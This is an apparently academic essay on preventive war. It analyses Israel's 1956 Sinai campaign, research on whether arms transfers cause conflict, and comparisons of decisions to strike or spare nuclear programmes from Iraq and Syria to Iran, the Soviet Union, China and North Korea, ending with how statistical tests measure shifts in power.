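Israel's leaders had disagreed about war with Egypt before the arms deal. Moshe Sharett, who was prime minister until November 1955 and then foreign minister, thought the Arab states would eventually accept Israel if it stayed strong and avoided provoking them. Moshe Dayan, the army's chief of staff, wanted a "second round" soon. Golani (2010) explains in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7* that Dayan believed Israel was losing the deterrence it had gained by winning the 1948–49 war. Ben-Gurion leaned towards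 Dayan's view but thought another war much riskier than Dayan did. In the spring of 1955, he proposed seizing the Gaza Strip, but the cabinet refused.

After Nasser's announcement, Ben-Gurion told Dayan to prepare for war the following summer. They also planned to seize the Straits of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israeli ships travelling between the port of Eilat and the Red Sea. Dayan wanted to act before Egypt could use its new weapons. In December the cabinet turned down the Tiran operation for the time being.

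Sharett's opponents blamed him for the delay, but Golani attributes much of it to the arms deal itself. Ben-Gurion told the government and the army that Israel would do nothing that could lead to war until it had a "counter arms deal". The deal made him more cautious, which is the opposite of what the simplest preventive argument predicts. Israel's military advantage was probably greatest that winter, when few of the Soviet weapons were ready for use.

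His caution makes sense if he thought Israel could catch up by buying weapons. Israel was also short of the fighters it would need if the war went badly. But Israel raided Syria in December while Sharett was in Washington asking for weapons, and the raid damaged his case. The United States remained unwilling to become Israel's main supplier.

France was more willing, because it believed Nasser was supporting the rebellion against French rule in Algeria. The first few Mystère jet fighters reached Israel in April 1956. On 26 June, shortly after Ben-Gurion had forced Sharett out of the foreign ministry, Dayan and Shimon Peres, the director-general of the defence ministry, signed a secret agreement with France for a much larger supply of arms. In return, Israel promised intelligence on the Algerian rebels and, if necessary, military action against Egyptian targets. The first shipment under this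 agreement arrived on 24 July.

### The agreement at Sèvres

Two days later Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France decided to retake the canal by force but wanted a pretext. From 22 to 24 October Ben-Gurion met French and British ministers and officials at Sèvres, near Paris, where Dayan suggested one. Israel would land a small force near the canal, and Britain and France would order both sides to withdraw. When Egypt refused, they would intervene as supposed peacemakers.

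Ben-Gurion suspected the British would abandon Israel once it had started the war. The agreement therefore limited Israel to its opening move until the British and French air forces were attacking Egypt effectively. France also agreed to station aircraft and pilots in Israel and protect its coast. These terms suggest that Ben-Gurion took the Egyptian bombers seriously even after Israel had spent a year looking for arms.

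Israeli paratroopers landed in Sinai on 29 October. Egypt had reduced its forces there because it expected an Anglo-French landing to the north. Britain and France began bombing Egyptian airfields on 31 October. Israel captured almost the whole peninsula in about a week, but American pressure forced it to withdraw by March 1957.

### Was the preventive motive necessary?

Levy and Gochal (2001), in *Democracy and Preventive War*, examined Israel's decision as a test of whether democracies fight preventive wars. According to Levy's later summary, they concluded that the preventive motive was necessary for the war, but so were other conditions.

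The French weapons make this conclusion harder to assess. Levy notes that Israel's failure to get arms from France or the United States strengthened its motive to attack. This explanation fits the winter of 1955–56, when Israel did not attack, better than October 1956, when French weapons had been arriving for months. If those weapons had restored the balance, Israel no longer faced the decline that was supposed to explain the war.

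On paper, they went a long way towards restoring it. By October Israel had about 60 Mystères, which were at least as good as the MiG-15, and a large number of French tanks. But it had only enough trained pilots to fly about 16 of the Mystères, so it needed French squadrons to defend its cities. Egypt had similar trouble. Golani writes that its forces in Sinai had not yet managed to put their Soviet weapons into operation.

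Both armies were therefore likely to improve over the next year, and it is not obvious which would have gained more. Israel had good reason to expect its pilots to be ready soon. If it was worried only about the number of usable weapons on each side, it could have waited until 1957. Its leaders may still have feared that the Soviet Union could keep supplying Egypt longer than France would supply Israel, but that fear concerns later shipments, not the 1955 deal.

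Israel's own intelligence reports are the strongest challenge to the preventive account. Laron (2009), in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, found that Israeli analysts still considered the Egyptian army no match for Israel's after the deal. Czechoslovak and Soviet reports also described Egypt's serious difficulty absorbing the weapons. If Ben-Gurion believed his analysts, he expected a much smaller loss of power than the list of tanks and aircraft suggests.

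This doesn't rule out a preventive motive. Israel could have expected to win a future war and still feared the damage that 50 bombers would do to its cities first. Leaders also sometimes distrust reassuring intelligence, especially when a mistake could destroy their country. Still, the reports make it hard to argue that Israel attacked because it was about to lose the ability to win.

### Why October 1956?

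The alliance with Britain and France explains the date of the war much better than the arms deal does. Israel would have two major air forces on its side for a few weeks, and it had no reason to expect another such offer. In *Arms Transfers and the Dynamics of Intervention*, Smith argues that such temporary support can lead to preventive war, because a state that expects a friendly power to abandon it later may attack while it can still count on direct military support.

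The two causes can also work together. Suppose Israel had a 70 per cent chance of defeating Egypt by itself, which would fall to 55 per cent once Egypt had mastered its new weapons. If war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, Powell's condition requires a drop of 25 points for very patient states, so this drop of 15 points is well short. Now suppose British and French help briefly raised Israel's chance to 90 per cent. If Egypt had no Soviet weapons, Israel's chance would fall back to 70 per cent when the allies left, and this drop of 20 points would still be too small. The Soviet weapons would lower it further to 55 per cent, making the total drop 35 points, which meets the condition.

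These numbers are invented, but they show how the arms deal and the alliance could both have been necessary, as Levy and Gochal's conclusion requires. They also show why an arms sale too small to justify an immediate attack might still lead to war a year later, when the rival finds allies.

The arms deal also contributed to the alliance. It angered the United States, which in July 1956 withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan. Nasser responded by nationalising the canal company, which gave Britain and France their reason to attack him. Without the deal there might have been no canal crisis for Israel to exploit. The deal could therefore have been necessary for the war even if Israel's fear of the weapons was not, so showing that the deal led to the war does not prove that Israel's motive was preventive.

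### Other reasons for the war

Israel's government publicly justified the attack by citing eight years of Arab raids and border violence. According to *Israel's way to the 1956 war*, many scholars have accepted a version of this explanation, in which the raids led inevitably to war. The raids killed civilians and frightened people in the border settlements, and Israel's reprisals grew larger. But Israeli officials usually distinguished this "day-to-day" security problem from the "basic" danger of an invasion by Arab armies. The raids had gone on for years without leading Israel to conquer Sinai, so they don't explain the timing of the attack by themselves.

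The closure of the Straits of Tiran gave Israel a more specific aim. It had planned to reopen them by force in 1955, and capturing them was one of its main objectives in 1956. When it withdrew, it obtained an American assurance of free passage. The closure was a present loss, and Israel might have fought over it even if the balance of power had been stable.

Some of Ben-Gurion's aims went further. Quillette's *Reshaping the Middle East* (2026) treats the war as part of an attempt to rearrange the region, and at Sèvres Ben-Gurion proposed dividing Jordan and changing Lebanon's borders. Bass (2015), in *A Surprise Out of Zion?*, writes that Israel was determined to overthrow Nasser. Removing him could serve a preventive purpose, since a new Egyptian government might give up its Soviet ties, but dividing Jordan would have done little about Egypt's tanks.

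*The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) puts more weight on Israel's economic crisis after the mass immigration of 1948–51. It argues that Ben-Gurion, the leaders of his party and the army formed a "war coalition" because each hoped to gain something from a war. This would help explain why some of them already wanted a war before Egypt bought the weapons.

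Other writers treat the arms deal as central. Mordechai Bar-On, who was Dayan's aide in 1956, argues in *The Gates of Gaza* that Israel's path to war began with the deal, according to a review in Middle East Quarterly. Finkel (2024) considers the campaign Israel's main example of a preventive war but accepts that it had other causes. The deal seems to have persuaded Israel's leaders to prepare for war and look for allies, and the canal crisis decided when they fought. It is much less certain that they would have turned down the same allies without the deal, because both Dayan and Ben-Gurion had wanted to use force earlier.

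### Do arms sales usually raise the risk of war?

Arms sales are easier to count than most sudden shifts in power, so researchers can look for a general pattern. In theory, a sale could make war more or less likely. It may provoke a rival to attack before the weapons arrive, but once they are in use, they may deter the rival or tempt the buyer to start a war.

Binder (2021), in *The effects of major conventional weapons imports on interstate and intrastate conflict*, reviews the main statistical studies, which disagree:

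- Baugh and Squires (1983) examined deliveries of tanks and aircraft to developing countries. They found that wars tended to occur at the same time as deliveries, with much less support for the idea that accumulated weapons cause later wars.
- Kiefer (1988) measured arms imports as a share of national income. Countries that imported more were somewhat more likely to go to war, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Imports did make it harder to restore peace once a war had begun.
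- Craft (1999) compared the total value of the world's arms transfers with the number of wars that began afterwards, and found that they rose together.
- Krause (2004) found that states receiving more arms from major powers were more likely both to start militarised disputes and to be the target of them.

Krause's result about targets is the closest of these to the preventive argument, but it has another plausible explanation. Governments buy weapons when they expect trouble, so a state attacked soon after buying arms may have bought them because it expected the attack. Timing does not show which explanation is right, because a rival's decision to attack should depend on when it learns of a sale, while a study of deliveries may record the weapons only when they arrive, or miss them if war interrupts the shipments.

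Research on civil wars has dealt with the problem of cause and effect more carefully. In *The build-up of coercive capacities*, Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues allowed for the possibility that governments import arms because they expect a rebellion. They still found that imports of major weapons made civil conflict more likely, though the increase was substantial only in countries already at high risk. In *Is Happiness Really a Warm Gun?*, Magesan and Swee (2023) used changes in the cost of American weapons that were unrelated to the buyer's politics. They found that purchases reduced government repression but made civil war more likely.

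Rebels, like states that start preventive wars, may attack because they expect their opponent to grow stronger. But the timing of violence provides little support for this explanation. In 46 sub-Saharan African countries between 1960 and 2022, new violence was more common when unusually large arms deliveries arrived, but it did not increase in the years before them. Rebels may have had less warning of these deliveries than Israel had of Egypt's in 1955.

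The relationship between buyer and seller also matters. *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict* studied nine states in long Cold War rivalries and found evidence that arms shipments encouraged a more aggressive foreign policy in some of them. It argues that relying on one or a few suppliers should restrain this tendency, because those suppliers can cut off the weapons in a crisis. In *Boom, Bling, Backbone, or Blip?*, Spindel argues that arms transfers often signal a political alignment. Israel had reason to see the Czech deal as both a delivery of tanks and a sign that the Soviet Union would support Egypt in future.

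That support made Israel's gains from the 1956 war less durable. Israel destroyed or captured much of Egypt's equipment in Sinai, but the Soviet Union soon replaced it. By contrast, Russia could not easily replace the port and railway that Japan seized in 1905. Attacking imported weapons does much less to stop a long-term shift in power if the supplier is willing to send more.

An imported weapon is also easier to bargain over, because the buyer can cancel the order or send the weapon elsewhere. In January 1997 Cyprus agreed to buy Russian S-300 anti-aircraft missiles, and well before delivery Turkey threatened to use force to keep them off the island. After almost two years of pressure from Turkey, Greece and Western governments, Cyprus agreed in December 1998 to send the missiles to the Greek island of Crete instead. A count of wars would not include this case, although the sale led to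 a threat of attack.

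## Nuclear programmes and other expected shifts: attacks made and attacks declined

Every sudden shift on Levy's list led to an attack or a war, so the list cannot show whether such shifts make war more likely. Correcting this selection problem requires comparing shifts that led to attacks with similar shifts that rivals allowed to happen.

Nuclear programmes suit this comparison because they lead towards a clear threshold, and because officials often wrote down their arguments about whether to bomb them. A list of nuclear powers would also be misleading, because it would leave out any state that lost its programme to an attack. Nine states built nuclear weapons after the United States, and no rival bombed the nuclear plants of any of them before the first weapon was ready, so the list makes attacks look very rare.

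In each of the cases below, some officials favoured using force. Comparing these cases can therefore show what makes a government that is tempted to attack decide for or against it, but not how often power shifts create that temptation.

### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

In the 1970s France agreed to build Iraq a research reactor near Baghdad, usually known as Osirak. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and tried without success to persuade France to cancel the sale. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, and Israel lost no aircraft.

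When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, the reactor had not yet started up and Iraq was still years from a bomb. Israel's government said it could not wait because the reactor would soon contain radioactive fuel, and bombing it then could contaminate Baghdad. The timing of the raid therefore depended more on this growing danger than on an expected rise in Iraqi strength. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election three weeks later and expected his opponent, Shimon Peres, to leave the reactor alone. Iraq was poorly placed to retaliate because it shared no border with Israel and had been at war with Iran since September 1980.

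In 2007 Israel learned that Syria, with North Korean help, had nearly finished a secret reactor in its eastern desert. The reactor's design was well suited to making plutonium. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September. Israel then kept silent so that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would not have to retaliate or admit what he had lost. Assad denied that the building had been a reactor and did not strike back.

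President George W. Bush had earlier turned down an Israeli request to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies were sure it was a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. After the mistakes over Iraq, Bush would not attack on that basis. The two governments had much the same information, but a few Syrian bombs would have changed Israel's position far more than America's.

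### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to prevent a shift in power that was not going to happen. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They thought it could build a weapon between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and UN inspectors reported in early March 2003 that they had found no sign that the programme had restarted. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended it in 1991. Saddam Hussein had been vague about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

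The invasion of Iraq is the kind of mistaken attack that Debs and Monteiro's model predicts when a state expects to lose little by attacking. The White House budget director suggested that the war might cost $50 billion to $60 billion, but direct military spending eventually passed $800 billion, and nearly 4,500 American soldiers died. Uncertainty about Iraq's weapons programmes does not fully explain the invasion, though, because inspectors were reducing that uncertainty when the United States attacked.

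Levy writes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi bomb as their main justification for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also had other aims, including removing Saddam, and the attacks of September 2001 had made them much less willing to tolerate hostile governments. If they would have invaded without the nuclear argument, the war was preventive only in how they presented it to the public.

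### Iran since June 2025

Iran was close to being able to make a bomb for years before any state attacked its enrichment plants from the air. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited uranium enrichment and accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. This was the kind of bargain Chadefaux describes, over the source of a power shift. The usual concern in the formal models is that the rising state will break such a deal, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from this one in 2018, while Iran was still complying. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons require.

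On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had started turning it into weapons, and might finish one within months or a year. American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon. The United States nevertheless joined the attack on 22 June, using its heaviest bombs against underground plants. Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

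Attacking Iran had also become easier and less dangerous for Israel. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence, and Assad's fall that December opened a route through Syrian airspace. Some of these advantages were likely to fade as Iran rebuilt. After Israel attacked, Iran fired about 500 ballistic missiles, which killed about 30 people in Israel, and the fighting ended after twelve days.

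The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026), but it is still unclear what happened to the enriched uranium. The IAEA's last figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since the bombing.

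Trump had described the programme as "obliterated", but in February 2026 he told Congress that Iran had restarted it. On 28 February, during negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They hit command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported strikes on nuclear facilities too. The United States also fought this second war to change the regime and punish the mass killing of protesters, so the preventive motive is harder to isolate than in 1981.

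The second war was also far more expensive. Iran attacked American allies around the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. By November the Pentagon put the military cost to the United States at $48.3 billion. Iran had probably held back in 2025 to keep the war short, and it had much less reason to hold back once its enemies were trying to remove its government.

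A June 2026 memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions rather than a permanent end to them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The United States could later reimpose sanctions, and Iran could enrich the uranium again if it still had working centrifuges. Shipping the uranium abroad would be much harder to undo, but Iran continued to refuse to do that, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The ceasefire collapsed in July after Iran attacked commercial ships.

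In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening more attacks on its nuclear sites. The threats give Iran a reason to keep inspectors out, which in turn gives its enemies a reason to keep threatening.

### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

The Soviet bomb was a larger shift in power than any of these, and the United States did not attack to prevent it. American intelligence thought the first test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it took place in August 1949. American leaders therefore did not know that their monopoly was about to end.

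The early test explains only part of their restraint, because a second shift was still to come. In 1950 the Soviet Union had very few bombs and little means of delivering them to American cities, but American planners thought it might be able to devastate the United States by about 1954. They therefore had several years' warning, and some officials argued for war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. The air force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week.

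Most officials thought a war would be long and terrible. The Harmon report, an American military study of 1949, estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It said the attack would probably not bring about a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning parts of Western Europe. NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war for similar reasons and because many Americans would find it repugnant. The United States instead formed NATO, rearmed and developed the hydrogen bomb.

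The two governments had tried to bargain over the bomb. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Each feared giving up its own protection while the other kept or built weapons, and the talks failed.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, which fits poorly with the hypothesis, which Levy takes from Copeland, that preventive war is more likely when two powers dominate the world. That period was the clearest example of such a world, and the United States was the declining side. The hypothesis may still hold when other things are equal, but in this case the expected harm from a war seems to have mattered more.

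China's first bomb was a smaller shift. The prospect alarmed President John F. Kennedy, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union might help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was not interested. By 1964 State Department planners had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance in Asia enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack, which would in any case delay the programme by only a few years. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

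American satellites had given good warning of the date, but not of how China was making the bomb. Analysts expected China to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a different plant. An attack on the suspected plutonium facilities alone would have started a conflict with China and left it with the material for a weapon.

### North Korea in 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and North Korea might have extracted it within months. The threat was unusually easy to observe, since inspectors had access to the site. American officials were confident that they could destroy the reactor from the air without spreading radioactive material.

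They were much less confident about what would follow. North Korea had thousands of guns near the border, many within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days, along with a very large number of civilians. The South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, opposed a strike.

In June the former president Jimmy Carter went to North Korea and obtained an offer to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October, North Korea stopped operating the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suitable for making weapons. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the agreement collapsed over American evidence that North Korea was also trying to enrich uranium. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

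### The Rhineland in 1936

The peace settlement after the First World War barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region along Germany's western border. While they stayed out, France could threaten Germany's industrial heartland and so offer some help to its allies in Eastern Europe. Germany sent in troops on 7 March 1936, and once it had fortified the region, France would no longer be able to pose most of that threat. Germany was also rearming quickly. Many critics have since argued that Britain and France should have fought then, when Germany was weak, instead of three years later.

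When Germany remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936, it sent only a few battalions west of the Rhine. But General Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told his government that Germany had 295,000 men available in the region, including lightly armed paramilitaries and labour-service men. He had no force ready for a quick advance and said that France would have to mobilise. An election was six weeks away, and French leaders were unwilling to mobilise without Britain. Ripsman and Levy found that Britain preferred to wait for its own rearmament to restore the balance.

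Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy summarises, adds that British and French leaders feared what would follow a victory. They thought a preventive war would lack legitimacy at home, and that the settlement would be unstable because Germans would reject it as unjust. France had recently experienced this in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, which it occupied in 1923 to enforce the peace terms and left two years later having gained little. Levy considers Silverstone's argument important but thinks it needs more testing, both on the 1936 case and on others.

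Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection to the bargaining models applies here. If a defeated Germany would soon have resumed its rise, a successful war in 1936 would have been worth much less than one might conclude from comparing the two armies.

### What separates the attacks from the refusals

The table summarises what each government expected before its decision. The entries for cost show what leaders feared, which was far from accurate in 1936 and 2003.

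| Case and decision | Expected shift | Warning | Feared cost of attacking | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iraq, 1981: attack | First bomb, some years away | Good: open construction | Low: Iraq was fighting Iran | Pressure on France |
| United States and Iraq, 2003: attack | First bomb, in one to six years | Poor: no programme existed | Low | Inspections and sanctions |
| Israel and Syria, 2007: attack | First bomb, some years away | Poor until months before | Fairly low | American diplomacy |
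| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025: attack | First bomb, in months or years | Good, with some gaps | Moderate, and lower than before | Talks under way |
| Britain, France and Germany, 1936: no attack | Loss of access to Germany, during rapid rearmament | Good | High | Rearmament |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–53: no attack | End of monopoly, then a threat to American cities | Poor on the first test | Very high | Alliances and rearmament |
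| United States and China, to 1964: no attack | Small arsenal | Good on timing, poor on sites | Moderate | Deterrence |
| United States and North Korea, 1994: no attack | Five or six bombs, within months | Good | Very high | Negotiated freeze |

The clearest difference between leaders who attacked and those who declined is how dangerous they expected an attack to be. Those who attacked thought they could contain the response, while in three of the four cases where leaders declined, they feared a major war. The exception is China, where an attack looked less dangerous than one on the Soviet Union, but American officials also expected less benefit from it.

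The size, speed and visibility of the expected shift do not distinguish the programmes that were attacked from those that were not. The Soviet bomb changed the balance more than any of the others, yet the United States did not attack. North Korea might have had its plutonium within months and was not attacked, while Iraq was still years from a bomb when Israel struck its reactor in 1981. The United States could watch the North Korean site at Yongbyon closely and did not strike it, but in 2003 it invaded Iraq over a programme that did not exist.

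The Syrian reactor and the one at Yongbyon are particularly useful to compare because North Korea had supplied Syria with a similar design, and aircraft could have destroyed either building. The clearest difference was that North Korea could have devastated Seoul in reply, whereas Assad had reason to fear a wider war with Israel. The comparison is imperfect because Israel decided whether to attack the Syrian reactor, and the United States decided whether to attack Yongbyon.

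Israel's policy towards Iran allows a comparison of decisions by the same attacker about the same target. Israeli leaders debated an attack for more than a decade, but did not carry one out until Iran and its allies had lost much of their ability to respond. But by then Iran also had a larger stock of highly enriched uranium, the Hamas attack of October 2023 had made Israelis less willing to live with threats, and Trump was more prepared to join in than earlier US presidents.

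This is roughly what Powell's condition implies. If a government expects a raid and the response to it to destroy only 2 per cent of what is at stake, a shift of just over 2 percentage points is enough to rule out every peaceful deal. But a powerful rival that can shift the balance a great deal can usually also do great damage when attacked. Large shifts may therefore lead to attack no more often than small ones, even if a larger shift, by itself, gives a stronger motive to attack.

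The alternatives to attacking are harder to compare. Every government had at least one, and those that attacked mostly trusted theirs less. However, a government that has decided to fight has good reason to say that diplomacy has failed, and one that wants peace has reason to exaggerate the burden of war, as Gamelin may have done. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just eight cases and the same two countries carried out all the attacks.

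### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

All the governments that made these decisions were democracies, so form of government cannot explain why some attacked and others did not. The attacks bear on Schweller's claim that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. According to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, declining democracies have instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending partly on whether the rising state was also a democracy. Stanley Baldwin, Britain's prime minister in 1936, later illustrated how reluctant voters might be when he told the House of Commons that campaigning for rearmament would have been the surest way he could think of to lose an election.

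Schweller counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, so the raids of 1981 and 2007 do not contradict his argument. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, eleven years after his article, easily passes that threshold. But Iraq was very weak compared with the United States, and Schweller argues only that public opinion and democratic institutions discourage preventive war against strong opponents.

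Levy thinks democracies are less likely to start preventive wars but could still start one. He cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought Americans would support bold action only out of "great anger or great fright", and not merely because a rival had become more capable. That fits the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when many Americans were still angry and frightened after the attacks of September 2001. Levy adds that American attitudes to preventive war have varied over time, which makes it hard to treat them as a fixed effect of democracy.

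Elected leaders also risk more from failure. Levy notes strong evidence that such leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war. The Republican Party lost control of Congress in November 2026, and many observers attributed the defeat partly to the economic effects of the war with Iran. The political risk did not stop Trump from starting the war, perhaps because he expected it to be short.

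Authoritarian states do not always act on the preventive motive either. Schweller points out that France, then an empire, stayed out of the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 although the winner was likely to dominate Germany. In 1969 Soviet officials sounded out the United States about a possible strike on China's nuclear facilities but did not attack. Germany and Japan did attack strong rivals in 1914 and 1941, which gives Schweller's argument some support, but neither faced a nuclear power. Since 1945 the danger of nuclear retaliation may have restrained both kinds of government enough to hide much of the difference between them.

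### What limited strikes achieved

A limited strike usually delays a shift in power instead of preventing it, so its value depends, as Levy noted, on how quickly the target can rebuild. Suppose a state would lose 2 units a year, starting now, if its rival had the bomb. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the total loss is equivalent to losing 40 units today. A two-year delay avoids 3.9 units of that loss, and a ten-year delay avoids about 16. If the state loses 5 units by striking, only the ten-year delay is worth it.

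Iraq lost its reactor in the 1981 raid but then expanded its effort to build a nuclear weapon. The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources and interviewed scientists from the programme, argued in 2011 that Iraq had been exploring a weapons option before the raid without a firm plan or the necessary organisation. After the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and ordered a secret programme, which concentrated on enriching uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. His account is disputed, but UN inspectors confirmed after the 1991 Gulf War that the programme had been very large and that foreign intelligence agencies had missed most of it.

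The reactor might not have produced a bomb quickly even if Israel had spared it. French technicians worked there and the IAEA inspected it, so Iraq would have had to deceive or expel both to make plutonium in any quantity. This strengthens the case that the raid was counterproductive, because it led Iraq to replace a programme that outsiders could watch with a secret one.

Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons anyway. Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that, since the late 1970s, he had hoped a bomb would let the Arab states fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of nuclear attack. He might have started a secret programme in the 1980s alongside a working reactor. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

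On this evidence, the raid almost certainly increased Iraq's effort and made it harder to detect. It is less clear whether the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because it also closed off the plutonium route for a time. The raid did not destroy the highly enriched uranium that France had supplied as reactor fuel. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to turn that fuel and some Soviet-supplied uranium into a weapon, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

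The strike on Syria's reactor was more successful than the one on Iraq's. Syria is not known to have tried to build another, and the Islamic State group, which captured the surrounding region in 2014, might have gained control of the reactor had it still been standing. Syria had little chance to start again before its civil war began in 2011. It had also relied heavily on North Korean expertise, while Iraq had trained many more scientists of its own. A strike may therefore have a longer-lasting effect on a programme that depends on imported technology than on one whose own experts can rebuild it, provided the supplier does not send a replacement.

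Iran is more like Iraq in this respect, because it designs and makes its own centrifuges. In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated that the first strikes had delayed Iran's programme by up to two years, while an early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency had suggested only a few months. Both estimates depended on whether the enriched uranium had survived and whether Iran had equipment that inspectors did not know about. In June 2026 the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*). Reuters reported that by November the agency still did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant. By then the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the programme.

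Negotiated limits have also failed, but some lasted longer than these estimated delays. The 1994 freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and inspectors could verify it. It did not cover all of North Korea's nuclear work, and North Korea eventually got the bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran had limited enrichment for only about three years when the United States left it, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

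Strikes may also persuade governments other than the target that a nuclear programme is too dangerous, or that they need a bomb before someone attacks them. Levy noted in 2011 that nobody had investigated when each effect is stronger. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme. In 2011 NATO air forces helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has since cited both Iraq and Libya as reasons to keep its weapons.

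## What counts of wars show

Comparing eight decisions can show what tempted or deterred a government, but not how much more likely war becomes when power is shifting. Researchers try to estimate that increase statistically from many cases, most of them peaceful.

Tests based on general measures of national strength have given weak and conflicting results, but tests on nuclear programmes, where researchers can identify the shift directly, have found stronger effects.

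### How the tests work

Most studies observe pairs of states year by year. A world of 190 states contains 17,955 pairs, and most of them, such as Bolivia and Nepal, could not realistically fight each other. Many studies therefore keep only "politically relevant" pairs, in which the two states are close together or at least one is a major power.

For each pair of states in each year, the researcher records whether a conflict began. Full-scale war, usually defined by at least 1,000 battle deaths, is very rare. Some studies therefore count militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These are far more common, but they can include incidents as minor as a navy seizing a few foreign fishing boats.

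The standard measure of a state's strength is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on states and their wars since 1816. The index averages a state's share of the world total in six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, soldiers and military spending. If a state's share of the world's soldiers rose from 2 to 4 per cent and its other shares stayed the same, its score would rise by only a third of a percentage point.

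The researcher also needs to measure change. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online teaching text, demonstrates a measure that Shirkey used in a 2020 study. It takes the ratio of the two states' scores this year and the same ratio next year, divides the smaller ratio by the larger, and subtracts the result from 1. If two states each have a score of 5 per cent, and one rises to 5.5 per cent while the other stays the same, the ratio goes from 1 to 1.1 and the shift is about 0.09.

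A regression then estimates how the chance of conflict varies with the size of the coming shift. It usually controls for how long the two states have been at peace, because states that fought recently are more likely to fight again.

### How far power moves in a year

By this measure, the relative power of two states rarely changes much in a single year. Among politically relevant pairs of states between 1816 and 2010, the average yearly shift was 0.08 and the median was 0.05, according to *Commitment Problems*. For two equally strong states, a shift of 0.08 raises one side's share of their combined capabilities from 50 to about 52 per cent. If that share approximates its chance of winning a war, an average year changes that chance by about 2 percentage points. Powell's condition requires a change of 25 points when war would destroy a fifth of the prize.

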